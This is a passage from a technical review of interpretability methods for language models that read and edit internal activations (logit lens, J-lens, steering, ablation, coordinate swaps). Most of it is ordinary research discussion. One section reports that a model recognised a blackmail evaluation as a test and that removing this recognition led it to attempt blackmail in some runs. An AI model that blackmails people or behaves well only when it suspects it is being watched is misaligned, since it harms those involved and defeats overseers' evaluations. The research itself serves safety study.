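Hendel and colleagues also decoded their vectors with the logit lens. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens included "English", and for naming capitals they included "capital" and "cities". These words describe the task but did not appear in the prompt.

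The full lists are messier. "Mason", "immer" and "Santi" all rank above "English". The fragment "gram" appears for both translation and a grammar task, and "Conc" appears for both translation and capitals, so some tokens probably rank high whatever the task. The list for capitals also includes "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", which are possible answers rather than names for the operation.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that function vectors, which are closely related to task vectors, sometimes decode to incoherent tokens even when adding them to the model's activations gives the right answer over 90% of the time.

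### Copying one thing while concentrating on another

Gurnee and colleagues state the instruction explicitly and apply the J-lens where the surrounding text can't explain what the lens shows. In the citrus task, Sonnet 4.5 copies "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and they take the reading at "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly". "Orange" ranks first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes comes near the top. At intermediate layers, the top tokens are "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine", "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". In the last few layers, the readout switches to "edly", the next token to copy.

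The words about thinking appear in earlier layers than the fruit, so someone who reads only one layer could find the operation and miss the item, or the reverse. The instruction named only the category, not "orange", but the word might appear merely because the model associates oranges with citrus, without holding it for any purpose.

Association is a less plausible explanation when the model is told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the J-lens gives "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven", along with "answer" and "equals". Copying the sentence requires neither number, and the two appear in the order of the calculation.

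In the third task, the model reads a passage of several lines and silently counts the characters in each. The second line has 40 characters. At the line break after it, the readout changes from "lines", "sentence" and "length" to "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The readout is roughly right, but a reader who didn't already know the count would have trouble telling which number was correct.

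Readouts can also reflect a model's progress through a task. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote out the numbers. The readouts contained "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness".

The unrelated sentence makes these readings easier to interpret, because the content read from the activations during ordinary conversation overlaps heavily with the text. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) used sparse decomposition to count the active words in Qwen3.6-27B during a short exchange about what the largest land animal eats. Each word was counted once for every layer and position where it was active. In the middle layers, the count was 326 for words from the exchange and only 42 for related words that appeared nowhere in it. On a prompt about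 sport, the count for sport words that weren't in the text was 123 in the middle layers and zero in the last eight.

### Focus, ignore and no instruction

To find out how often the readings work, Gurnee and colleagues ran many trials of all three tasks on models of different sizes, with several phrasings of each instruction. For categories and arithmetic, they counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first at any layer and position. For line widths, they measured precision, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width.

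Without an instruction, the target almost never appeared in the models' readouts. When the models were told to focus on it, it appeared on a substantial share of trials, and larger models tended to do better. When they were told to ignore it, it appeared much less often but still on some trials. Counting a hit anywhere in the grid is lenient, but the same search found almost nothing on trials without an instruction, so the search alone can't explain the hits.

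The difference between focus and no instruction is harder to interpret because, of the two, only the focus prompts mention the target. For categories and arithmetic, a bare mention raised the target's rate of appearance nearly as much as an instruction to focus on it. The ignore condition is better evidence that the models respond to the instruction. Its prompts also name the target, with phrasings such as "X is irrelevant to this task", but in every model the target appeared much less often than after a bare mention.

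The wording of the instruction strongly affects the results. When the instruction was "do not think about X", the target appeared in the readings about as often as when the prompt only mentioned it. On the line-width task, Opus 4.5's precision varied between 14% and 56% across phrasings that ranged from a direct order to count the characters to a vaguer one to figure out the column number. A model that fails with one phrasing may still be able to hold the item in mind, so it is worth trying several before concluding that it can't.

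In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports "moderate success" in replicating this kind of experiment, called directed modulation, on Qwen 3.6 27B. He was surprised that it worked at all and has no good hypothesis for how it works.

Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept still reached the top five words in the readout in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" did in 82%. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

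Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure. "Damn" may instead be a response to the prohibition itself. The suppression failed almost every time, so there were too few successes to distinguish the two explanations.

### Two instructions at once, and a secret choice

A model can follow two silent instructions during the same copying task, but their effects don't always appear at the same position in the text. When the instructions concerned citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at "ook" and neither appeared at "on". When they concerned citrus fruits and 3² − 2, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on", so a reading at "ook" alone would have missed the arithmetic.

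Gurnee and colleagues took the tokens where the first task was in the top ten and measured how often the second task was too. For two concepts, the rate was 46%, close to the 53% they got by pairing readouts from separate prompts. For a concept and a sum, it was 9%, against 29% for separate prompts. The calculation seems to keep other content out of the tokens it occupies. Its answer also appeared less often when the model had a concept to hold as well, reaching the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the calculation was the only task.

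In another experiment, a user asks the model to pick one member of a category and keep it secret. The item that the assistant-trained model later named was already at or near the top of its readouts while it was processing this request, which was typically not the case for the base model. This is a better example of an item held in mind than "orange", because the model's later answer shows which item it picked. However, the experiment used only seven prompts, and it measured the item's best rank at any position in the user's message.

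### The same passage under two questions

An instruction can change a readout without naming an item for the model to hold in mind. Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before the same passage, so any difference in the readouts over the passage must come from the question.

One passage leads up to an adjective. When the model was asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. When it was asked what part of speech the next word would be, tokens related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Similarly, "past" never appeared while the model read a past-tense passage in order to continue it, but it did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

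Four more pairs of questions, about dialect, register, grammatical number and tone, gave the same pattern. The model used the property under both questions in each pair. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" whether or not the name of the dialect was readable. So the model may have detected the tense even when "past" is absent from a readout.

When the question asks for the property's name, the model is about to output that name, so the lens could be picking up an early version of the answer. A related experiment on character counts avoids this problem by having the model give only the first letter of the count. Number tokens still appeared in the readouts, although the model never wrote a number.

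Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an instruction changes how the model represents the passage itself. They gave a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They tracked the word "python" in the J-lens and, separately, the output of a probe that distinguishes real Python from other code. They had removed the probe's J-space component so that it couldn't simply detect the word. They repeated the test for verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 passages for each.

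The instruction typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Passages that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. So "python" can rank high while the rest of the activation still represents JavaScript. That ranking reflects what the prompt told the model to imagine rather than the model's judgement about the code. The reverse also occurs. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the ranking.

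### Repeat or switch

Gurnee and colleagues also built a prompt in which the model has to work out which of two strategies to follow. The prompt contains a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the latest outcome made the model either happy or sad. The model has to consider whether to repeat or switch its previous choice, then reply with a single character. It answers A in the happy version and B in the sad one.

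At the period that ends the prompt, the J-lens gives "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad version. Both versions name both strategies, so echoing the prompt would not produce this difference.

The researchers then swapped the strategy directions between the two versions. The happy prompt now produced B and the sad prompt produced A. Nanda found this example particularly compelling because he sees no good reason for the period to represent "repeat" or "switch" if the model is only predicting the next token, and he has no good alternative explanation for the result.

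The evidence is strong for this pair of prompts, but the history ends in A in both, so repeating always means answering A. The result would look the same if the swap pushed the model directly towards one letter. That seems unlikely, since the directions came from words about strategy, but a history ending in B would distinguish the two explanations. If the swap from "repeat" to "switch" changes the strategy, it should then change the answer from B to A.

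### "What does this mean?" in Qwen

Some readouts seem to describe an operation that nobody asked the model to perform. While replicating the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed four Chinese tokens, which they call interpretative meta-tokens, that kept appearing on ambiguous text. Three of them, including 什么意思, mean roughly "what does this mean", and the fourth means "this sentence". Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for such phrases, so a single-token lens can return them. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations that the lens can't return as single tokens.

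The meta-tokens first appeared at the line break after a line about a drummer boy. The line reads like prose until the break suggests a song or poem, and "song" and "poem" appeared in the readout shortly afterwards. When the team put "A poem:" before the line, the meta-tokens mostly disappeared. They also appear on crossword clues, puns and gibberish, and much less often in Wikipedia articles. They are fairly common in ordinary chat data too, which the team had not yet examined in detail.

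To test whether the tokens matter, the team subtracted the tokens' J-lens directions from the activations (negative steering). Qwen normally recognizes "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but with the steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. It also stopped rhyming when continuing a poem, and it answered a message marked "(wordplay)" without any wordplay. The team generated 50 responses per prompt and had a language model judge whether each one recognized the context. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens*, a fuller account of the work, reports that this steering consistently lowered the recognition rate, while steering with random vectors had little or no effect.

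These results are preliminary. The team tested only two prompts in each of the three categories, chosen because the meta-tokens were prominent in them. For every prompt and vector, the team used the strongest steering that left the responses coherent. Steering at any single position had no effect, and neither did ablation in most cases. The team explains that the J-lens direction may only approximate the real one, so removing it would leave some of the signal. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if strong steering disrupts something else.

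The pun is also weaker evidence than the rhyming poem. Qwen normally responds to the pun by explaining the double meaning of "beat", so steering away from "what does this mean" might just discourage explanations, whereas its normal continuation of the poem explains nothing. Steering with the directions of other meaningful Chinese phrases would be a stricter control than steering with random vectors. Nanda leaves open whether the tokens represent an intention to work out the context, a side effect of doing so, or confusion.

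The follow-up found two more candidates. One is 大概率 ("most likely"), which often appears when a question has several reasonable answers. On each of five such prompts, Qwen committed to a single answer less than 12% of the time without steering, and much more often when steered away from the token. When asked where John went for more pencils, the steered model said he went to the stationery store instead of listing the possibilities.

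The other candidate, "gcd", appeared on every least common multiple question the team tried. One way to find this multiple is to multiply the two numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor (GCD). The J-lens direction for "gcd" had no causal effect, so the word might be only an association. But the team also built directions for particular GCD values by averaging activations over questions that shared the same value. For 27 and 90, the GCD is 9 and the correct answer is 270. When the team replaced the direction for 9 with the one for 3, Qwen gave 810 in the examples shown, which is 27 × 90 / 3. The decoded word had therefore led the researchers to a quantity that the model uses.

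The team ran an automated search through prose, question sets, mathematics, legal text and chat logs but found few others, and described itself as "fairly disappointed". Most of the frequent candidates were predictable from the surrounding text, and only a handful passed all the filters. The team attributes this mainly to the restriction to single tokens.

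## Testing a reading by changing the activation

Even if a lens ranks "spider" first in the middle of the spider prompt, only an intervention can show whether the model uses "spider" to reach "8". A J-lens makes this intervention easy to try, because the direction used to read a token can also be used to edit the activation.

### Steering, ablation and the coordinate swap

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$. Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along $v$:

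$$\text{steering:}\;\; h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation:}\;\; h - \frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

Steering requires the experimenter to choose a strength $\alpha$, and a large enough $\alpha$ can make a model say a word whether or not it fits the prompt. Ablation avoids this choice, but the experimenter can predict only that something will get worse, which many kinds of damage would also cause.

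The coordinate swap makes a more specific prediction. It takes a source token $s$, which the lens has found, and a target token $t$ to put in its place. With the two J-lens vectors as the columns of a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $c$ contains the two coefficients that bring $V c$ closest to $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps them.

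For example, let $v_s = (1,0,0)$, $v_t = (0.6,0.8,0)$ and $h = (3.6,0.8,5)$. Three units of $v_s$ and one of $v_t$ add up to $(3.6,0.8,0)$, so the coordinates are 3 and 1. Swapping them gives one unit of $v_s$ and three of $v_t$, which add up to $(2.8,2.4,0)$, so $h$ becomes $(2.8,2.4,5)$. The third entry stays 5 because both vectors have a zero there.

The dot products of $h$ with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, because the vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for this.

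| Edit | New activation | Amount of $v_s$ | Amount of $v_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.6, 0.8, 5) | 3 | 1 |
| Steering by 2 along $v_t$ | (4.8, 2.4, 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Ablation of $v_s$ | (0, 0.8, 5) | −0.6 | 1 |
| Swap | (2.8, 2.4, 5) | 1 | 3 |
| Swap at double strength | (2, 4, 5) | −1 | 5 |

Ablation pushes the amount of $v_s$ below zero because it also removes the part of $v_t$ that points along $v_s$. The directions for "spider" and "ant" probably overlap too, so ablating one would disturb the other.

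One can also write the swap as

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

In this form, the swap steers the activation from the source towards the target, with a strength equal to how much more of the source than of the target the activation contains. The swap has little effect when the lens detects little of the source.

Swapping the coordinates a second time undoes the first swap, so an edit that covers several layers has to hold them at their exchanged values instead of exchanging them again at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues call their multi-layer swaps "clamped" and usually apply them at every token position.

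### From saying a word to reasoning with it

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), which predates the J-lens, compared the logit lens, the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders by how well their directions could steer a model. Sparse autoencoders are networks that split activations into many features for people to label. The models were small by current standards, from GPT-2 to Llama3-8b. On 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke, the researchers strengthened one of ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, and checked whether the output mentioned it.

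For a given size of edit, edits made with the two lenses generally succeeded most often. They made the model mention the topic in about 50 to 60% of outputs while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. The probes had classified their training and test sentences with 100% accuracy but needed much larger edits, probably because they had picked up other differences between the sentences. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

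Showing that the lens direction for "coffee" makes a model say "coffee" is a weak test of a reading, because lens directions come from the weights that produce words. Swapping an intermediate value is a more demanding test, because the word that should appear in the output is different from the word that was edited.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations changes its top answer from "8" to "6". The researchers tried the same kind of edit on a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night," which the model completes with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the J-lens already shows "fight". When "fight" is replaced with "light", the model ends the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned rhyme therefore affects the word before it,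 although the swap may also have favoured "morning" directly, because "morning light" is a common phrase.

In another example, a prompt in Chinese asks for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answers 大 ("big"), and the J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to 长 ("long"). In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is cautious about cases like this because he expects the English and Chinese tokens for a word to have similar vectors that differ mainly by language. Editing "big" would then partly edit 大 as well.

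Gurnee and colleagues measured how often swaps work on 50 two-hop questions, which require an unstated intermediate fact to reach the answer. They replaced this intermediate with a random member of the same category and counted a success only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

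They also tested whether one edit works for many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, main language and continent to the ones for China. The full test had sixteen questions, four each about countries, months, animals and numbers, with twelve pairs of items per question. Of the 192 trials, 76 succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the swap was made at double strength.

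The success rate depended heavily on the category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country trials succeeded, but none of the 48 number trials did. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the expected new answer often appeared further down the ranking.

A third set of tests concerned the model's reports about its own choices. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in its activations, it named rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the replacement towards the top of the model's predictions, although every replacement had started outside the top ten.

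On its own, this result is nearly circular, since the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is by definition a direction that disposes the model to say "Rugby". A related experiment put a delay between the edit and the model's report. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they added the vector for "lightning" during the user's message. The model said "lightning" when it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, but not before. The model also named the injected concept in most trials with other concepts.

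### Whether the vector already contains the answer

Suppose the vector for "France" points partly in the direction of "Paris", and the vector for "China" partly in the direction of "Beijing". Swapping the country vectors would then also partly swap the capitals, so the new answer would not show that the model had retrieved the capital from the country.

If overlap were the full explanation, swapping the capitals should work as well as swapping the countries at every layer. Suppose all four vectors have length 1, each country overlaps with its capital by $\rho$, and no other pair overlaps. An activation that contains an amount $a$ of "France" then has a dot product of $a\rho$ with "Paris" and 0 with "Beijing". Either swap exchanges these two values, so both edits would change the answer's scores equally.

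In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier than the answer swap, by the median. This supports the view that the model first represents the country and then computes the capital from it. But the comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it provides little evidence about the other 30 percent.

Nanda considers a subtler version of the same objection. A model might represent "Paris" as a general direction for French things plus a direction for capital cities. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could compute both parts at once and add them, without first identifying France. Swapping France and swapping Paris should again have similar effects in this case, so he counts the difference in depth as evidence against this version.

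Nanda's own replication with Blank and Bhatia had the opposite result. On their two-hop questions for Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate had a weak effect in the right direction, and swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy. The team could only use questions that Qwen answers without writing out its reasoning, and these included pairs like France and Paris, which may be related in the additive way he describes. His explanation seems likely, but the two-hop result still lacks clear confirmation outside Anthropic's models.

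The other causal results were mixed:

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Translation-like tasks | Replicated for both readings and swaps |
| Naming a chosen item | Weak but positive effect of swaps |
| Two-hop facts | Weak effect; swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhymes | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The team measured how much the probability of the new correct answer changed, not whether that answer ranked first, so the weak effects can't be compared directly with the 54 to 70% from the original experiment.

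The failures on rhymes and arithmetic matter because overlap between vectors is a poor explanation in those tests. In the arithmetic swaps on Sonnet 4.5, the effect of inserting 63 depended on which intermediate value it replaced, and no fixed relation between the vector for 63 and an answer could produce that. The country questions had the highest success rate of the sixteen, but an additive explanation is also most plausible for them.

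Anyone repeating the two-hop test should therefore run both the answer swap and the intermediate swap over several ranges of layers. They should also choose questions whose answers are not an obvious attribute of the intermediate, such as the number of legs on a spider rather than the capital of France.

### Directions found without the lens

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so it may find reportable content only because of how it selects them. The model might compute its answers using quite different directions for the same concepts, and those directions could be just as effective.

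To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate without using the lens. For China, they collected prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations and subtracted the average over all intermediates. Then they split this direction into its J-space part, which is a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance.

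The researchers repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop questions, using either part alone. They also ran a similar test in which the model named a chosen item. In that test, they took the direction for each concept from the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept. The J-space part used up to 16 vectors and accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. They scaled all edits to the same size and counted a trial as a success if the new item reached the top five predictions.

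| Directions used for the swap | Two-hop answer changes as expected | New item enters the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two tokens | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part only | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder only | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% | 0% |

After an edit to only the remainder, later layers may detect the new concept and write its J-lens vector into the residual stream, so the effect would still depend on the J-space. The test in the last row prevents this by clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values in an undisturbed run. With these coordinates clamped, editing the remainder had almost no effect.

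When the measure is how readily the model names an item, a split in favour of the J-space is close to what one should expect. J-lens vectors are averages of slopes, which describe how a word's score changes with the activation. If the score for "Rugby" depended linearly on the activation, the part of any vector along the slope of that score would have the whole effect on it, however small that part was, and the rest would have none.

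The same reasoning applies less directly to the two-hop questions. The vector for "China" comes from slopes towards saying "China", while the test counts whether the model says "Beijing". The definition doesn't require later layers to find a country's capital using the same part that disposes the model to say the country's name. The comparison of 61% with 28% is therefore more informative. The remainder still had a real effect of its own before clamping.

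The drop from 28% to 6% is a little harder to interpret because clamping blocks the new country but also holds the old one in place. With France still present at its usual strength along the J-lens vectors, the model receives conflicting information, and its answer matches the J-space. This is good evidence that the J-space part takes priority, but it doesn't show that the remainder would be useless if the J-lens vectors indicated neither country. One could test that by clamping the old country's J-lens coordinates at a neutral level, such as their average over many countries.

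### Damage and the size of an edit

Changing an activation can also damage the model's processing in ways unrelated to the concept. The scoring of swaps partly guards against this, because damage might stop the model from answering "8" but wouldn't make "6" especially likely. Gong and colleagues' tests of phrases support this, since swaps along random directions hardly ever produced the expected answer.

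Ablation needs a control of the right size. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the component of an activation along a random direction typically has about 0.02% of the activation's squared length. Removing that component does almost nothing, so any meaningful direction would look important by comparison. A matched-norm control changes the activation by the same amount as the ablation, at the same layer and position, but along other directions.

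Gurnee and colleagues used such controls when they asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness. At each position, they ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors in layers 38 to 54. The models still wrote fluently, but their language became detached and mechanical, and a score for experiential language fell sharply. The matched-norm control changes left the score near normal. Some of these used directions from the model's own activations on unrelated text, which is a fairer comparison than random noise because the model's later layers normally receive such directions.

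A control can also use a related concept. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. The model had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. The researchers ablated the vector for the implied concept at different depths on 63 such items that the model normally answered correctly.

Ablating "France" in layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France, but it raised the probability of wrongly saying "France" about fivefold on the question that required avoiding it. An equally large change along another country's vector had a much smaller effect. In layers 75 to 92, the ablation made "France" less likely on both questions. General damage to the model doesn't explain this pattern well, and neither does the idea that ablating a word always makes the model less likely to say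 it. The model apparently needs the representation of France in the earlier layers to avoid naming it.

Longer outputs introduce another problem, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. In the blackmail test described earlier, Sonnet 4.5 often writes in its reasoning that the scenario looks like a test. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words, the share of responses that mentioned being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number that attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

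Nanda points out that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing certain words. Once a response contains "this is clearly a test", the rest tends to follow from that statement, so removing it could change the behaviour even if the middle layers were otherwise unaffected. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even in responses that didn't mention a test.

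There were about 52 such responses. If leaving out the statement were enough to produce blackmail at the ablated rate of 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 responses would be about 2%. This calculation treats the responses as independent and otherwise alike, which they probably weren't. A better control would prevent the model from writing the same words while leaving its activations alone. If blackmail rose as much as it did under ablation, the ablation would provide little evidence about whether the model recognizes the test without saying so.

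### Pathways the model does not normally use

An edit can be misleading even when it is specific and the right size. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component along some direction with the value from another run.

A very small network is enough to show the problem. It receives a number $x$, stores three values and computes its output from them:

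$$(p, q, r) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2q + r$$

The network copies $x$ into $p$ but never uses that copy. It would use $q$, but $q$ is zero for every input. All the information therefore reaches the output through $r$.

We can patch the activation for $x = 1$, which is $(1,0,1)$, along the direction $(1,1,0)$ with the value from the run for $x = 5$. The patch adds $(2,2,0)$, which gives $(3,2,1)$ and an output of 5, exactly what the network would output for $x = 5$. But the patch leaves $r$ unchanged. It gets this output by turning a difference in the unused $p$ into a change in $q$, a pathway that is dormant on every real input. The matching output is therefore misleading evidence that the network keeps its number along this direction.

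Makelov and colleagues reported directions of this kind in GPT-2 models, using a training procedure that searched for the direction that best changed the answer. In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed that procedure, replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They also argued that the reported cases resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what to call the effect. Either way, a successful patch may work through values that never occur naturally.

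J-lens vectors avoid one source of the problem, since they aren't chosen by a search over the test prompts. But they come from slopes, and a slope measures what a change would do even if the model never makes that change. In the small network, the slope of the output is $(0,2,1)$. This direction is perfectly good for reading, since its dot product with $(x,0,x)$ is $x$, but it is less good for editing. Patching along it from $x = 1$ to $x = 5$ adds $(0,1.6,0.8)$, and the output rises from 1 to 5, as it should, but 3.2 of that increase of 4 comes through the dormant $q$.

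The split into two parts can mislead in the same way. The real difference between the two runs is $(4,0,4)$. Its part along the slope, $(0,1.6,0.8)$, has 10% of the squared length and the entire effect on the output. The remainder, $(4,-1.6,3.2)$, has 90% of the squared length and no effect, even though it contains most of the change in $r$, the only value the network actually uses. These proportions are very similar to those reported for the J-space. Finding that a small part has a large effect and the large remainder has none is therefore not enough to show where a model normally keeps a concept, though this doesn't mean that the J-space results are an artefact.

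A safer edit adds a difference between real activations. Adding $(4,0,4)$ turns $(1,0,1)$ into $(5,0,5)$, which the network does produce, and $q$ stays at zero. The earlier check on the timing of the arithmetic trace used an edit of this kind, and its result agreed with the J-lens, so dormant directions are unlikely to explain the timing for that prompt.

Another way to address the objection is to find the components that carry an injected concept and check whether they also carry concepts in normal text. Gurnee and colleagues did this for attention heads. They used the weights alone to pick the 1% of heads in the readable layers that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, then set these heads' outputs to zero. The rate at which the model reported an implanted thought fell from 54% to 9%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate.

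The selected heads also affect the J-lens's readings when nothing has been injected. On ordinary documents, removing them left only 67% of the J-lens's top 25 tokens in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86% for random heads. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions. So the injected thought moves between positions through heads that the model regularly uses to carry content the J-lens can read. The experiment doesn't test what the later MLPs do with an edited activation.

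### What a failed swap can mean

Many swaps fail, and the simplest possible cause is that the edit was too small. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps across the sixteen questions worked best when the activation had a high cosine similarity with the source word's vector before the edit. They interpret this as a sign that the model was using the word. But some of this relationship follows from the formula, because the edit's size is proportional to $c_s - c_t$, so the edit is small when the source word is only weakly present in the activation.

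With the strength doubled, a net 25 more trials succeeded, which is consistent with edits that had the right direction but were too weak. But doubling also moves the activation further from anything the model normally produces. In the worked example, it changes the coordinates from 3 and 1 to −1 and 5. A success at double strength is therefore weaker evidence than one at normal strength.

The result of zero out of 48 for numbers has two plausible explanations. The model may handle small numbers without using the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. The arithmetic swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show that at least some number vectors can work, which slightly favours explanations specific to these questions.

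J-lens vectors are approximations, and Nanda expects their errors to do more harm in editing an activation than in reading one. Steering strongly in the negative direction can remove what ablation leaves behind, but it also amplifies the effect of the vector's errors.

Huang and Wang show how much the choice of directions can matter. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of the Canadian flag and asked for either the country or its capital. Swapping the directions for the single tokens "Canada" and "Australia" in the model's activations changed the country answer to Australia, but the capital answer remained Ottawa. From this result alone, one might conclude that the model finds the capital without using the country.

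They then replaced a larger set of directions. To build the set for Canada, they took the activation for its flag, subtracted the average for other flags and approximated the difference with up to 25 J-lens vectors, which can include words like "maple". With $P$ as the projection onto the combined directions for both countries, the edit is

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,h_{\text{Canada}} + P\,h_{\text{Australia}}$$

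It takes the amounts along these directions from a real run with the Australian flag and keeps the rest of the Canadian activation. This time the capital changed to Canberra as well.

Across 50 flags, five directions per country chosen in this way redirected nearly every capital answer, while a set of about eight tokens that only named the country in different forms and languages redirected fewer than half. The researchers excluded the names of capitals from the chosen directions, which rules out the most obvious way of inserting the answer, but not the additive relation between countries and capitals that Nanda describes. The better result is also harder to interpret, because the chosen directions capture much of what distinguishes the two activations. Their success shows that this information affects the capital answer, but it doesn't show that the word "Canada" in the readout does.

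The result also depends on how the new content is added to the activation. Huang and Wang also tried removing the source's directions and then adding an average direction for the target. Using more directions suppressed the original answer more strongly but produced the new one less often. Checking only whether "Ottawa" disappeared would therefore have favored the worse edit.

A model may have more than one way to reach an answer. Huang and Wang tested for this by replacing the flag with a plain grey image. Components of the normal activation were necessary if replacing them with those from the grey run made a correct answer wrong, and sufficient if inserting them into the grey run restored the correct answer. In every set they tried, replacing the country's directions broke fewer capital answers than replacing the capital's own directions. A swap can therefore redirect an answer even when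 the model could have reached the original answer without the swapped directions. Sometimes a lens also finds a word clearly, but swapping it doesn't change the behaviour because the task doesn't depend on it.

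## When readable content is unused, and used content is unreadable

A model given a passage in Spanish could name the language, answer a question that depends on the language, or continue writing in Spanish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the word "Spanish" appears in the readout in all three cases, but changing it affects only some of them.

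### "Spanish" in four tasks

The passages were short prose texts that never named their language. The model had one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For the last task, Gurnee and colleagues inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. In every task, they swapped the J-lens coordinates of "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

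| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a language switch | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks. When the model had to name the language or infer something from it, its answer followed the swap on essentially every trial. The swap had little effect when the model had to continue the passage or detect a switch.

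Most failed swaps are hard to interpret because the edit may have been too weak or along the wrong direction. Here the same swap changes the answer to another question about the same passage, so neither explanation is likely.

The swap covered only the question, though, so the passage tokens kept their Spanish content and attention could still retrieve it. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on "Spanish" at the question tokens, but it provides less evidence about "Spanish" at the passage tokens. Extending the swap to the passage would test this. The language detection example is also weaker evidence than the continuation, because a model that tended to answer "Yes" would give the same answer before and after the swap.

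A model's activations retain a lot of information that the current question doesn't call for. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly every property of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including properties of objects that the question didn't mention. The tuned lens's scores for just the top two answer tokens, followed through the layers, retained much of this information.

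The model may use some of this information, since finding a blue sphere requires checking the colours and shapes of the other objects. But the sphere's material and size don't affect the answer, and probes could recover even these from the model's highest final logits. Information that is irrelevant to the question can therefore persist all the way to the output.

### A count that the lens doesn't show

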